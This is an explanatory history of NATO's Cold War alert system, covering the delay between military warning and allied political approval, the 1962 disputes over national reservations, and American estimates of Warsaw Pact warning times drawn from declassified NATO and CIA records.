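# NATO's alert system and the delay between military warning and allied political decision

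## What had to happen between a warning and an allied response?

During the Cold War, NATO's alert system set out the measures by which the Western allies would move from peace to war. Military commanders watched for signs of an attack and could take some precautions on their own authority. For larger steps, such as calling up reservists or bringing troops from overseas, they needed the agreement of all the member governments. Reaching that agreement would take up some of the days between a warning and an attack, leaving fewer for preparation.

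Twelve states founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization in April 1949 and promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. West Germany joined in 1955. That year the Soviet Union formed the Warsaw Pact with its allies in Eastern Europe, including East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Planners on both sides expected a war in Europe to be fought mainly in Germany, where the two alliances faced each other across a land border.

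The Warsaw Pact had an advantage over NATO. According to the CIA's *Soviet Concepts for Initial Military Operations Against NATO in Central Europe* (1977), 58 Pact divisions were already in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Soviet planners no longer thought they had to bring up ground forces from the USSR before a general offensive, so long as most of their allies' troops in the region took part.

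NATO had large forces in Germany, but its plans also relied on troops based elsewhere and on reservists who were still civilians. The United States practised moving its troops to Germany every year in an exercise called REFORGER, short for "return of forces to Germany". NATO's history of its own military structure lists huge stocks of equipment, placed in Europe in advance, among the alliance's main Cold War efforts. These stocks allowed American troops to fly in and find their equipment waiting, according to a July 1976 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. keeps ahead of Warsaw Pact*. Britain had to call up individual reservists and the part-time Territorial Army, and both steps required the authority of Parliament, according to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare. Units already in Germany had to leave their barracks for positions nearer the border.

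If all this happened too late, NATO might have to use nuclear weapons early in a war or be overrun. *Restoring NATO's Flexible Response*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1983, reported real concern about this.

### Who had to act

The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), by tradition an American, was the officer who would ask for an alert. Dwight Eisenhower was the first SACEUR. The commander's headquarters, SHAPE, opened in France in April 1951 and moved to Belgium in 1967.

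SACEUR, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had limited power in peacetime because most of the troops in his plans still took orders from their own governments. NATO's *Study on Alert Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Plans* (1962), written by a group of American, British and French officers called the Standing Group, states that NATO's commanders would have no authority to deploy forces until governments granted them operational command. In West Germany's case, the government in Bonn decided when to grant it. The country's ambassador to NATO, Grewe (1962), wrote to the alliance's acting Secretary General that November that German forces assigned to NATO would pass to SACEUR on the declaration of a Simple Alert, the lowest formal stage, or of the emergency measures against surprise attack.

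The North Atlantic Council (the Council), NATO's highest political body, ranked above SACEUR. At first it consisted of foreign ministers, who met only four times between September 1949 and May 1950. Since 1952 it has also met in permanent session, where each member government sends an ambassador, called its Permanent Representative. They argue, report and persuade, but they act on instructions from their capitals. The Secretary General chairs their meetings but cannot overrule any of them.

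France left the integrated military structure in 1966 but remained a member of the alliance. The other allies then moved collective defence planning to the Defence Planning Committee, which they had seldom used before and on which France chose not to sit. The committee lasted until 2010, when the Council took back its work.

### Agreement without a vote

NATO (2023) says that it decides by consensus, without voting, and that members consult until they reach a decision acceptable to all. The same rule applies in every committee below the Council, with at least one exception. NATO says the national chiefs of defence elect the chairman of their Military Committee by simple majority. The consensus rule developed through practice and does not appear in the founding treaty. Michel (2024), a former director for NATO policy at the Pentagon, notes that the treaty expressly requires unanimity for inviting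 a new member but gives hardly any guidance on how to decide anything else.

Consensus is a slightly easier test than unanimity. The Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress, stressed that a government does not have to vote for a proposal, but must object openly if it wants to stop it. When NATO went to war over Kosovo in 1999, for example, polls put Greek opposition to the intervention at 95 per cent, yet the Greek government chose not to object and kept its own forces out of the combat missions. Michel argues that this room to acquiesce matters enormously in practice. However, a commander may get approval and still not know how much each ally will contribute.

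Ambassadors often come to a meeting without an authoritative national position. NATO can then use the silence procedure, in which the chair circulates a written proposal with a deadline and the proposal passes unless a government objects in writing by then. An objection "breaks silence" and normally sends the text back to committee. The deadline gives a ministry time to read the proposal and consult, and limits how long it can go without answering, but it cannot make an unwilling government agree.

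### Following one warning

In the mid-1970s, the gaming and analysis staff of the US Joint Chiefs wanted to know how long NATO would take to respond to a warning. Brown, Kelly and colleagues (1975) wrote an imaginary crisis for them in *The Timeliness of a NATO Response to an Impending Warsaw Pact Attack*. In it, the Pact mobilises for 30 days and then attacks. The scenario is a convenient example to follow.

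The early firm sign in their script is unusual supply activity, at about the time the Pact begins to mobilise. Reports of ground units moving come later, and finally Washington and Moscow break off diplomatic relations. This order is plausible. The CIA (1978) described the Pact's political and economic preparations for war alongside its military procedures, so there would be much to notice besides military movements.

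Intelligence officers at SHAPE then have to decide what the signs mean. They see the reports but not the plan behind them, and heavy supply traffic could equally be part of an exercise. In the 1975 script, SACEUR asks for special authority to check the reported build-up, which takes some days. The CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* describes a process marked by ambiguity and continual reassessment, in which policymakers would receive their warning in increments.

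Once SACEUR thinks an attack likely enough, he recommends that the allies mobilise, and the decision then passes from the military to political authorities. Before that, he can step up the intelligence watch, tighten security and order some of the lower alert measures, as far as governments have authorised him in advance.

In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the Council discusses the warning. The allies review the existing intelligence and ask for more, while national services send separate reports to their own governments. Some countries start their own preparations, and others wait.

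Meanwhile, each ambassador needed instructions from their government. On 5 December 1962, the Council's chairman asked the delegations that had not yet given their governments' views on the Standing Group's alert study, dated 28 October, whether they could do so that morning (NATO, 1962). The Council was therefore still waiting for some governments five weeks after the study's date. Because this was planning and not a response to an alarm, the delay is little evidence of how fast governments would have acted if Soviet divisions had been moving. The study itself had urged defence ministries and the Council to develop the emergency procedures they still lacked, so that they could work around the clock in a crisis.

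After an alert was approved, each government still had to issue its own orders, which in some countries would severely disrupt civilian life. At a Council meeting on 19 October 1962, the Norwegian representative explained that alerts in his country meant a widespread call-up, with grave political and economic consequences (NATO, 1962). Governments had also reserved many individual measures for later decision. General Guérin of the Standing Group said that these reservations would leave staffs with 1,222 messages to send and decipher when communications were overloaded or already partly destroyed. The Belgian representative concluded that the alliance "must move at the pace of the slowest member government".

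Finally, the troops had to reach their destinations. The Standing Group noted that many alert measures took several days to have any effect, so it thought lifting reservations at the last minute could be disastrous.

### Counting the days

Military planners call the day a side begins to mobilise M-day and the day of the attack D-day. A single timeline with these two days and the steps above can show the whole problem.

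*Warning time* runs from the first usable sign of an attack to the attack itself. *Decision time* runs from that same sign to an authorised allied response. What matters to the soldiers is the difference:

days left to prepare = warning time − decision time

Brown and colleagues divide the delay into two parts. The *commander's lag* (their "SACEUR lag") ends when SACEUR makes his recommendation. The *Council lag* (their "NAC lag", for North Atlantic Council) runs from then until the allied governments approve it. Together they make up the *mobilisation lag*, the number of days by which NATO's M-day follows the Pact's.

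In a hypothetical case, NATO has 14 days of warning and takes nine days to decide. The first usable sign appears on the day the Pact begins to mobilise.

| Day | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pact M-day; first usable sign | Both clocks start |
| 3 | SACEUR recommends mobilisation | Commander's lag: 3 days |
| 9 | Governments approve; NATO M-day | Council lag: 6 days |
| 14 | Pact attacks (D-day) | Left to prepare: 14 − 9 = 5 days |

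The Pact has had 14 days to get ready and NATO five. The nine-day gap is the mobilisation lag, which equals the decision time here only because the sign came on day 0. Suppose that bad weather or good Soviet security hides the preparations until day 2, and that SACEUR and the governments then work as fast as before. Warning time falls to 12 days and approval slips to day 11, leaving NATO three days to prepare. Decision time is still nine days, but the mobilisation lag has grown to 11. With only a week's warning and the same nine-day decision time, the attack would come two days before the approval.

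The arithmetic is simplified because it assumes that nothing is ready before approval and that preparation starts immediately afterwards. Brown and colleagues said that SACEUR's own measures, and those of governments acting alone, would markedly improve NATO's readiness in the meantime. Five days of full mobilisation would leave NATO better prepared if they followed a week of quiet preparation.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows how long the warning time will be until it is over. Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, an article drawn from her training handbook for American warning analysts, cites a study of 162 military operations with a set D-day. About 44 per cent of them started late and 5 per cent early. An ambassador on day 3 of the invented case cannot know that 11 days remain, and the attacker may not know either. In theory, a postponement gives the defender extra days, but Grabo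 warns that it can also do harm, because people are slower to believe an alarm when nothing happened after the last one.

### Two kinds of warning

Specialists separate strategic from tactical warning because a few hours' warning is of no use to people who need days to decide. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) summarises current usage. Strategic warning concerns the emergence of an important threat that calls for action to deter it or defend against it, while tactical warning concerns when and how a near-term attack will come, who will make it and what the target will be. For NATO, strategic warning meant days or weeks, long enough for governments to meet and reservists to report, whereas tactical warning gave a commander minutes or hours to scatter his aircraft or man his guns. Grabo calls tactical warning an operational problem for the commander, since even three hours leave political leaders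 little time to reach a new decision and carry it out.

Grabo thought governments should not wait in the expectation that evidence would improve as an attack came closer. She had seen that expectation built into the official American definition of strategic warning, as notice that hostilities "may be imminent". Movements of whole formations and their supplies are the hardest preparations to hide, and they often begin weeks or months ahead. In the last days, the attacker issues ammunition, holds staff conferences and passes final orders, most of which can be concealed. There may even be a lull in activity. Strategic warning in her sense is therefore a forecast that an attack is probable, with little indication of the date.

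In her example from August 1945, Japanese intelligence had watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months. It judged correctly that they would attack the Japanese army in Manchuria and that they would be ready at any time after 1 August. The army still had no immediate warning when the attack came, around midnight on 8 August.

NATO's governments would have had to agree on a response while an attack was only probable, with no good reason to expect certainty in time. Ikani distinguishes between the quality of a warning's analysis, its delivery to the right people, and decision-makers' readiness to accept it, and she finds that success in one does not ensure success in the others. In NATO's case, decision-makers in every capital had to accept the warning, and a single unconvinced government could delay the rest.

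## Who could order each stage of alert?

In a study dated 28 October 1962, since declassified, NATO's Standing Group set out what SACEUR could order himself and when he had to ask the governments first. The study concerned the alerts needed to accompany NATO's plans for a crisis over access to Berlin, but its summary of the alert system covered the whole alliance. The same rules bound SACEUR and his two counterparts for the Atlantic and the English Channel, known together as NATO's "major commanders".

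The Formal Alert System was for a crisis that built up gradually. It would take the allies from peace to war through Simple, Reinforced and General Alerts, in that order. The State of Military Vigilance, a set of precautions for a tense period, ranked below it. The Counter-Surprise Military System was for an attack with little or no warning, and had two states, Orange and Scarlet. Commanders could combine the three systems as a crisis changed. The Standing Group did not explain how Orange differed from Scarlet, so the times in the table come from orbat85.nl's *NATO Commands*, which describes the alliance in 1985.

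| Stage | Purpose | Who declared it | Approval | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of Military Vigilance | Purely military precautions that forces could keep up for a fairly long time | A major commander | None at the time, if governments had delegated the authority beforehand | None |
| Simple Alert | First stage of an orderly move from peace to war | A major commander | The governments, through their Permanent Representatives | If delay might endanger their forces, major commanders and their immediate subordinates could use authority that governments had already delegated |
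| Reinforced Alert | Second stage | A major commander | The governments, through their Permanent Representatives | A major commander could consult the Standing Group and get approval from each government concerned |
| General Alert | Third stage | The Council, or Permanent Representatives acting individually for their governments | The governments | None |
| State Orange | Helping forces survive an attack expected within hours | A major commander or an immediate subordinate | None at the time, if governments had delegated the authority beforehand | None; the state was itself for emergencies |
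| State Scarlet | The same, for an attack under way or expected within an hour | As for State Orange | As for State Orange | If the nations concerned had agreed, a major commander could pass the power down to army group, tactical air force and similar naval commanders |

Who could order an alert depended heavily on pre-delegation, the authority that governments gave a commander in advance. Each government decided separately how much to give, so SACEUR might have wide powers over one country's troops and narrow ones over another's. Some governments could not give any more. According to NATO's record of a Council meeting in November 1962, the Italian representative said that Italy could not grant SACEUR wider powers in advance for constitutional and political reasons.

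The emergency exceptions for the Simple and Reinforced Alerts look similar but gave commanders different powers. A commander who feared for his forces could declare a Simple Alert without asking anyone, within the limits of his delegated authority. For a Reinforced Alert he still needed permission, however urgent the situation. The exception only let him skip the meeting of Permanent Representatives and approach the governments one by one. This may have helped, because he could apply the alert, or single measures from it, in only part of his command. A government that refused would presumably have held back only its own forces.

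SACEUR had most freedom to act when an attack was hours away. With ten days' warning he needed the governments' agreement, even though that was long enough for measures that a few hours would not allow, such as calling up reservists. States Orange and Scarlet contained only the measures forces needed to survive and remain able to fight. They could save aircraft from being caught on the ground, but they could not replace mobilisation.

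### Two drafts, five days apart

The Standing Group had issued a first version of its study on 23 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. It approved that version early because of "the present international situation", according to a covering memorandum, NATO's *Study of Alert Measures in support of Berlin Contingency planning* (1962). Both versions describe the alert system in the same way, but they differ on what SACEUR would do over Berlin.

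Both versions cover the moment when the Western powers decide to send a small probe towards Berlin to test whether Soviet forces would let it through. In NATO's first version, SACEUR "might declare" a Simple Alert at that point, and also State Orange if the probe went by air. Five days later the Standing Group changed this to "request authority to declare" the Simple Alert and removed State Orange from that step. For the next phase of the crisis, it likewise changed "would declare" to "would request authority" in the provision for commanders to declare a Simple Alert.

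The officers also dropped their claim that a government which agreed to the Berlin plans should be taken to agree to the accompanying alert measures and to lifting its reservations. Under the revised text, governments had only to understand that the plans would not work unless the measures came in time. Neither version gives a reason for the changes, all of which moved power from the commanders back to the governments during the most dangerous week of the Cold War.

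### What an alert set in motion

An alert stage was a long list of separate measures, each with its own code. NATO's study, as amended in May 1963, names 20 measures from the Simple Alert, the lowest formal stage, that SACEUR might want before he asked for the whole stage. Under these measures, he would man his headquarters, collect more intelligence and guard against sabotage. Assigned forces, which governments had already set aside for his command, would use reservists to come up to full strength. Troops would prepare demolitions, and atomic weapons would move from their storage sites to the units that would fire or drop them.

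SACEUR could request several of these measures but not order them. He could recommend tighter border controls and the screening of refugees, and ask for closer surveillance of suspected enemy agents, but governments controlled the police and border guards who would do the work.

The Reinforced Alert affected civilian life much more. The Standing Group picked out 16 of its measures for a serious Berlin crisis. They included censorship of private communications, military cooperation with or control of the police, requisitioning, and preparations to evacuate some areas. Governments would mobilise and hand over certain earmarked units, which they had promised to SACEUR for a later stage. NATO's naval commanders would take control of fishing vessels and make final preparations for offensive minelaying.

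SACEUR needed operational command before he could deploy troops, and its transfer was also on the Reinforced Alert list, under the code ROB. Some governments had agreed to transfer it sooner. According to NATO's record of the Council meeting on 21 November 1962, Germany had previously waited for the Reinforced Alert but now accepted the transfer at the Simple Alert or under the Counter-Surprise system. SACEUR could declare State Orange himself, so in a sudden emergency he could in principle take command of the German forces without waiting for the Council. Canada let him take command of its assigned forces whether or not anyone had declared the related stage.

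### Approval of a stage did not release every measure

SACEUR could declare a Reinforced Alert once all the governments had approved it in the Council, but he still could not count on every measure in it. Each government could enter a national reservation against a measure, which meant that it would not carry out that measure until it had made a further decision of its own.

Canada's system shows how this worked in practice. As its representative explained to the Council on 21 November, Canadian officials sorted the measures into four categories:

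- Category I: commanders could use the measure with or without a declaration of the related alert stage.
- Category II: the measure had to wait for the declaration.
- Category III: the government had reserved the measure.
- Category IV: the measure did not apply to Canada.

The Canadian chiefs of staff were not satisfied with Category II. The Berlin plans called for certain Reinforced Alert measures while NATO was still at Simple Alert, but Category II measures had to wait until Reinforced Alert was declared. Until then, they were as unavailable as reserved measures. This affected four of the Atlantic commander's measures, including the one that would give him operational command. The chiefs ordered a review aimed at moving all four into Category I.

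Three NATO records roughly indicate how common reservations were in the autumn of 1962: the account of the 21 November meeting, *Alert Measures* (1962) and *Alert Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Plans* (1962). Representatives of six governments gave figures.

| Government | Reservations | What its representative said |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 22, on the Reinforced Alert alone | There had been 33 in July |
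| Denmark | About 20 | Danish authorities were reviewing the question urgently |
| United States | 11 | Some would go soon |
| Canada | 5 | The government hoped to keep only one |
| Netherlands | 2 | It had dropped three that no longer applied to the country |
| Greece | 2 | The military was studying whether to drop one |

These numbers are a poor guide to how much trouble each ally would have caused. The one reservation Canada expected to keep covered the mobilisation of two-thirds of a division. Those troops would have had to wait for ships and cross the Atlantic, so Canadian officials thought the reservation would make no difference in a Berlin emergency. A single reservation on operational command could do far more damage, and Turkey held one until 28 November. The Dutch figure fell because the new "forward strategy" had made three measures irrelevant, and the reduction gave SACEUR nothing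 he could use.

### What the reservations cost

NATO's Standing Group listed five kinds of harm that reservations would cause. Commanders would not know whether or when they would get a reserved measure, and finding out would take many signals just as operations were starting. Countries would begin the same measure at different times, which could cause serious disorder if it involved moving large numbers of troops. Some operational steps, such as alerting forces, mobilising units and preparing demolitions, would come too late, and commanders could not rely on ships whose status and location were uncertain. Supplies would suffer because many reservations applied to logistic measures that took a long time to carry out. A few reserved measures were vital in themselves, above all the transfer of operational command.

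The harm to coordination depends on which government is late. When eight governments release a transport measure on Monday and a ninth releases it on Wednesday, all nine lose two days if the ninth controls railways that the others need. Otherwise the eight can go ahead, and the delay affects only one contingent. The Standing Group did not try to say which case was more common, and it gave no estimate in days for any of the five harms.

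It proposed modest remedies, asking governments to review their reservations continually and remove as many as they could. If a government could not remove one before a crisis, it should tell the major commanders when, or in what circumstances, it would do so. This would have left the final decision with the government while helping SACEUR plan. He could have prepared differently for a measure that would follow the closing of the road to Berlin than for one that might never be taken.

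The Secretary General wondered whether the Standing Group's requests to the Council mainly meant better communications between NATO's headquarters in Paris and the capitals. Guerin (1962), in *Alert Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Plans*, relayed the Standing Group's answer that it wanted more. It wanted the Council to press governments for arrangements to tell the commanders quickly when they withdrew a reservation, and to monitor whether governments made these arrangements. It also wanted the Council to prepare its own emergency procedures that it could use at once, with details of how fast they would work.

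### Why governments would not let go

The Council debated the reservations on 11 October 1962 (NATO's record is dated 19 October), before the Standing Group had finished its study. By then SACEUR had concluded that further talks with individual governments would achieve nothing, because the obstacles were political. The Belgian representative said the Berlin plans were a "false show of firmness" if they depended on alert measures that governments had not fully delegated. General Calmel of SHAPE replied that the same would then be true of all NATO's military plans.

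Several governments cited legal difficulties. The German representative said that Germany had to amend its constitution before it could carry out certain measures. It also had to keep a reservation on requisitioning because of how German law divided power between the federation and the states. He was certain, however, that the government could lift the reservation in time in an emergency. The French representative doubted that constitutions were the main problem and suspected that national prestige mattered more. He thought much of the difficulty would disappear if everyone understood that the nations would act at the critical moment.

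Germany's next move lends some support to his suspicion. On 21 November its representative announced that the government would lift five more reservations from 10 January 1963, including the one on requisitioning. The legal objection had lasted less than six weeks. However, the German cabinet had approved draft emergency laws in the meantime, so the lawyers may have had a real problem and then found a way round it.

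The Italian, Norwegian and Danish representatives broadly shared the French confidence that governments would act when they had to. The Belgian answered that good intentions were no substitute for lifting reservations. The Standing Group's representative did not question anyone's will, but his point that reservations would cause extra messages is the stronger argument, because staffs would have to exchange them even if every government was certain to say yes. The French argument did not address this problem. The British representative took a middle position, saying that a government might keep the final decision for itself but should at least make sure that it would have the legal power to decide when the time came.

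The Dutch and Norwegian representatives objected that an alert could be out of proportion to the event that prompted it. According to NATO, the Dutch representative said on 21 November that even a Simple Alert would mean extensive mobilisation and far-reaching civilian measures in the Netherlands. These steps might follow from a small operation on the road to Berlin, he said, and would be extremely hard to reverse. He had already warned in October that requisitioning cars, for example, might alarm the enemy unduly. His Norwegian colleague argued that if the allies could send a probe and withdraw it, they needed alert measures that they could withdraw just as easily. He wanted governments to choose the measures based on the situation and the effect they hoped to have on Moscow.

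The military answered that a small operation could lead to a large war. SACEUR had told the Council that any step under the Berlin plans carried a risk of war, so NATO had to be ready for the consequences before it moved. The commanders feared that fighting would start while their forces were unprepared, which could lose them the opening battles. The Dutch and Norwegians feared that the preparations might provoke an attack that nobody had planned and so help to start the fighting.

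The Canadian representative was also concerned about timing. Civilian precautions needed public announcements, so they were more likely to escalate a crisis than military measures that could be kept secret. An alert that began too early might also be impossible to sustain, and standing down would weaken the Western position over Berlin, so on this view a quick decision was not always a good one.

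The Dutch wanted SHAPE to work out in advance which measures would apply for each country and each Berlin plan. That might have allowed governments to withdraw reservations that they kept only because the standard list was too broad. The Council would also not have had to discuss which measures to use once the crisis had begun. The Standing Group's representative replied that nothing would be automatic, that the commanders would request authority in each phase, and that governments should have prepared for those requests by then.

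### The Council's decision of November 1962

The Council took up the Standing Group's recommendations again on 28 November (NATO's record is dated 5 December). The American representative urged every government to approve them. He said governments were doubly protected because they would have to approve both the military operation and the alert that went with it. He also wanted the Council to have a war room with proper communications. The United States, which supplied SACEUR, still held its own 11 reservations, so it had not given him unrestricted authority either.

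Britain held few reservations, none of them on a measure that its representative considered vital to the Berlin plans. But he gave his approval on the condition that some measures, particularly those that brought assigned forces to full strength, would wait until the government had declared mobilisation with Parliament's authority. He could not say in advance when in a crisis ministers would declare it. Even without any reservations, therefore, Britain could not have promised SACEUR full-strength units on a particular day.

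The representatives of Greece and Turkey had no final instructions, although both hoped to accept. The chairman circulated a draft decision anyway. In one paragraph, the Council "invited" national authorities to carry out the Standing Group's urgent actions, which included reviewing reservations and giving notice of when they would be withdrawn. The Italian and Portuguese representatives said this possibly went further than their authorities would accept, but they agreed to it because the invitation was not mandatory.

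The Council then reached consensus and took note of the plan for matching alert stages to the phases of a Berlin crisis, "as a basis for further detailed planning". Governments also agreed to keep their emergency arrangements under constant review. Beyond what some had already offered individually, none promised to lift a particular reservation by a particular date. A firmer text would probably have failed, since Italy and Portugal had indicated that they could not accept one.

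Gregh (1962), a senior official on NATO's international staff, summarised the position for the Secretary General on 28 December. The major commanders were to report every quarter on their talks with governments, starting on 1 January 1963. Staff had set up a liaison between the Council and the military authorities. The Council's own emergency procedures were still a draft, which the American delegation had for comment until mid-January. Gregh also suggested asking governments to confirm that their defence ministries had emergency procedures. Two months after the Standing Group had called the matter urgent, NATO had a reporting system and fewer reservations, but the Council still had no agreed way of working round the clock.

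The regular reports were a Belgian and Dutch idea. In October the Belgian representative had proposed that the Council review every country's progress together, so that governments could encourage one another. He said that if his German colleague could report positive steps, he would have a better case to put to his own government. This was a sensible way to use a Council that could not give orders, and it suited peacetime work, but in a crisis there would be no time to wait for the next quarterly report.

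### From 1962 to the 1980s

The basic rules had not changed by June 1965. In NATO's *Alert Stages/Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Planning* (1965), a background paper for the Standing Group's representative, not an official reference, SACEUR still requests authority for a Simple Alert once the allies decide on a probe. State Orange was again one of the possible states of readiness during air operations over Berlin. The larger Berlin plans required a full Reinforced Alert, and staff would also have to complete many measures that existing schedules placed after M-day.

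SHAPE was rewriting its document on alerts for Berlin and had told the Standing Group in September 1964 that it would change the codes of some measures. The Standing Group and then the Council would have to approve the new text, so the governments had to approve the rules of the alert system as well as its use. NATO's military staff were also about to discuss MC 67/1, a paper on alerts in general.

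If requests for an alert went to the Defence Planning Committee after France withdrew from the integrated military structure in 1966, SACEUR no longer needed French consent, because France had no seat on the committee. Every government that remained could still object. The withdrawal also made NATO depend more heavily on Belgium and the Netherlands as its rear area for supplies and reinforcements, as orbat85.nl notes, so a delay by either government could hold up troops from other countries.

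It is uncertain whether alert requests actually went to the Defence Planning Committee. Orbat85.nl's description of the system in 1985 still has the Council approving the Simple Alert and declaring the Reinforced and General Alerts. But the description relies partly on the Standing Group's 1962 study, so it is weak evidence of the rules two decades later. It also differs from the 1962 rule for the Reinforced Alert, under which the major commanders declared the alert once governments approved. This difference may reflect a new rule or just a shortened account of the old one.

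The site is more reliable on the Dutch army, for which it draws on an alert manual from February 1987. More than 70 per cent of that army's wartime personnel were reservists or others who had to be mobilised, and most of its corps was stationed in the Netherlands, far from the sector it was to defend in Germany. The Dutch therefore could not wait for the formal stages of alert. They planned to activate the National Reserve Corps and recall soldiers on short leave once SACEUR declared Military Vigilance, which needed no meeting of the Council. If the situation looked urgent enough, the army's corps might also start moving to Germany, and the first of three phases of mobilisation might begin.

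In 1962 Dutch officials complained that a Simple Alert required too much of the country for a limited crisis. In 1987 the Dutch had plans to take some of the same measures at the stage before Simple Alert. A willing government could therefore prepare without waiting for its allies. But SACEUR's declaration did not oblige it to, and whether the Dutch corps moved would still have depended on how ministers in The Hague judged the danger.

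## How much warning did NATO count on, and how much did reinforcement need?

The value of an early start by one ally depended on how much warning it had, and the amount of warning Americans expected changed greatly during the Cold War. According to Grabo, the 1966 US national estimate said that analysts would probably recognise a Soviet intention to attack only a few hours ahead, if at all. By April 1990, American analysts expected NATO to have 40 to 50 days' notice of a large offensive.

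Part of the change was in what analysts meant by a warning. The 1966 judgement was about intent, and analysts accepted then that signs of higher Soviet readiness might come somewhat sooner. Later analysts focused on readiness. They undertook to tell their government when the Warsaw Pact was getting into a position to attack, which would give political leaders more days of warning but leave open whether an attack would follow.

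These were also American judgements. The other allies had their own intelligence services and could interpret the same signs differently, so they might not agree with Washington about when a week's warning had begun.

### The estimates of the 1970s and 1980s

The CIA (1974) believed that the Pact had designed its system to mobilise nearly all the forces for a European war in one to three days. Its analysts had little doubt that most of these forces could assemble in about three days. They traced the system to European military history, where countries that lost the initiative had often lost territory and major battles before they could use their full strength.

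Other American assessments had treated an offensive by 85 to 90 divisions, after weeks of preparation, as the main threat. A 1975 national estimate departed from this view, and the CIA explained why two years later. A Soviet build-up might prompt NATO to build up too, or even to strike first, so Soviet planners had a reason to begin a war with the forces already in place.

The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe* (April 1978) was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies that also recorded their disagreements. The agencies counted Pact forces in "fronts", wartime formations of roughly 20 divisions each, and estimated how long the Pact would need to prepare attacks of different sizes. They revised the figures in 1984, giving both a minimum time and a more realistic one.

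| Attack | Approximate size | Preparation, 1978 | Warning, 1978 | Preparation, 1984 (minimum; realistic) | Warning, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing start | 10 to 15 Soviet divisions and several East German ones (1978); a few divisions (1984) | Under 24 hours | Signs within hours, but perhaps no firm judgement before the attack | About 24 hours | As in 1978 |
| Two fronts | 40 divisions or slightly more | 4 days | 3 days or more | 5 to 6 days; 7 to 10 days | 4 days or more |
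| Three fronts | 50 to 60 divisions | 8 days | 7 days or more | 8 to 9 days; 10 to 12 days | 7 days or more |
| Five fronts | 90 divisions | About 2 weeks | About 12 days | About 2 weeks; up to 3 weeks | Just under 2 weeks |

For the two-front and three-front attacks in 1978, the warning is one day shorter than the preparation, because the agencies were confident that they could tell the government within a day that the Pact had begun to move to full readiness. For the five-front attack, they allowed for missing the first day or two of preparation.

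NATO was confident of warning because the Pact would have to do so much to prepare for war. Someone close to the Soviet Politburo might tell a Western intelligence service of its decision to attack, although analysts would struggle to judge such a report without other evidence. Soviet leaders would then have to prepare their public and secure the support of their East European allies, whose loyalty worried them. Putting industry, farming and civil defence on a war footing would take weeks or months, whether they started before the war or during it.

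The Pact also had formal stages of readiness, similar to NATO's alerts, with one set for the armed forces and another for civilian administration and the economy. The agencies thought the Pact could not hide a declaration of Full National Defence Readiness or the measures that went with it, even if Moscow did not publish the declaration, because so many officials would have to know about it. They expected deception to obscure some signs but not the overall pattern. They also expected the Pact to interfere with some Western intelligence collection, perhaps including satellites, once it thought war inevitable, and this interference would itself be a strong warning sign.

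The argument is persuasive, but no war with NATO had ever tested it. The CIA acknowledged in 1984 that American intelligence had never seen the Pact prepare on the scale needed for such a war. American intelligence had watched exercises and the Soviet preparations for intervention in Afghanistan and Poland. The agencies were not certain they could always tell an exercise from preparations for war, though they thought the scale and the political context would help.

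US intelligence agencies also disagreed about how long the Pact would prepare before attacking. In the CIA estimate of 1978, the US Army's intelligence chief thought it would most probably attack after four to eight days, when he calculated that the balance of forces would favour it most. That would give NATO between three and seven days' warning. The other agencies expected the Pact to take at least eight days, which would give NATO at least seven days' warning.

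US intelligence agencies also disagreed about what might make the Pact rush into an attack. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought it would attack with only two fronts if it believed that NATO was about to attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the intelligence chiefs of the armed services thought it might also do so to forestall a NATO mobilisation, even one meant only to strengthen the allies' negotiating position. On that view, a decision to mobilise could itself shorten the time left to carry it out. The Dutch and Norwegian ambassadors had expressed a similar worry over Berlin in 1962.

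### A sudden effort or a slow crisis

In 1984 the agencies admitted to what the CIA called a "troubling inconsistency" in their earlier work. They had always expected a war to follow a severe crisis, during which the Pact would gradually raise its readiness. Yet they had calculated warning times for a crash effort by forces starting from their normal peacetime condition. People had come to treat these times as the "bottom line", although the agencies themselves thought they had little relevance in a crisis.

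Breakdowns, bad weather and confusion would probably stretch the Pact's preparations well beyond the minimum times. Even the realistic times left out training for newly mobilised units, and the weakest divisions would need about 30 days to reach the lowest acceptable standard, plus the time to move forward. But if the Pact had already spent weeks calling up reservists and filling its units, it could complete the last steps much faster than the table suggests.

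The agencies still expected to recognise those last steps within 24 hours. They would have issued several warnings by then, based on signs such as large call-ups, shorter and more intense training cycles, and unusual exercises at weekends or on holidays. Each sign could have an innocent explanation. A government that acted on the early warnings might have weeks to prepare, while one that waited for the last steps might have a few days.

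The CIA said that Pact deception could shorten the time for countermeasures, particularly if policymakers waited for unambiguous proof. The figure of just under two weeks for a five-front attack also assumed that leaders would react quickly to the first warnings, so it was partly a forecast of their behavior.

The American agencies thought they would soon agree on what the Pact was able to do, but might not agree until late on whether it meant to attack. NATO's 16 governments would have to act on the same evidence, and the agencies could not promise them a united opinion about Soviet intentions when it would be most useful.

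### Why the estimates grew in 1989

In September 1989 the CIA told American leaders to expect four to five weeks' warning of the attack that Pact planners would prefer, with four fronts in the first wave and one or two more behind them. An attack with three fronts in the first wave would give two to three weeks' warning. If the Soviets sent their troops in as soon as they were in place, without the minimum training, the warning would be shorter, but still at least two weeks for four fronts and at least one week for three.

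The CIA attributed the longer times partly to changes in the peacetime readiness of Soviet units and partly to Soviet respect for NATO's improved forces. It also said that American analysts had come to understand better how the Pact would go to war. NATO may therefore have had more time in the early 1980s than its planners believed, though the CIA did not say how many of the extra days came from this better understanding.

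In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would withdraw six tank divisions and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (1990) estimated that after the cuts the Pact would need 40 to 50 days to prepare a four-front attack and 35 to 45 days to prepare a three-front one. If it skipped the minimum training, it could prepare the four-front attack in 18 to 25 days and the three-front attack in 9 to 16.

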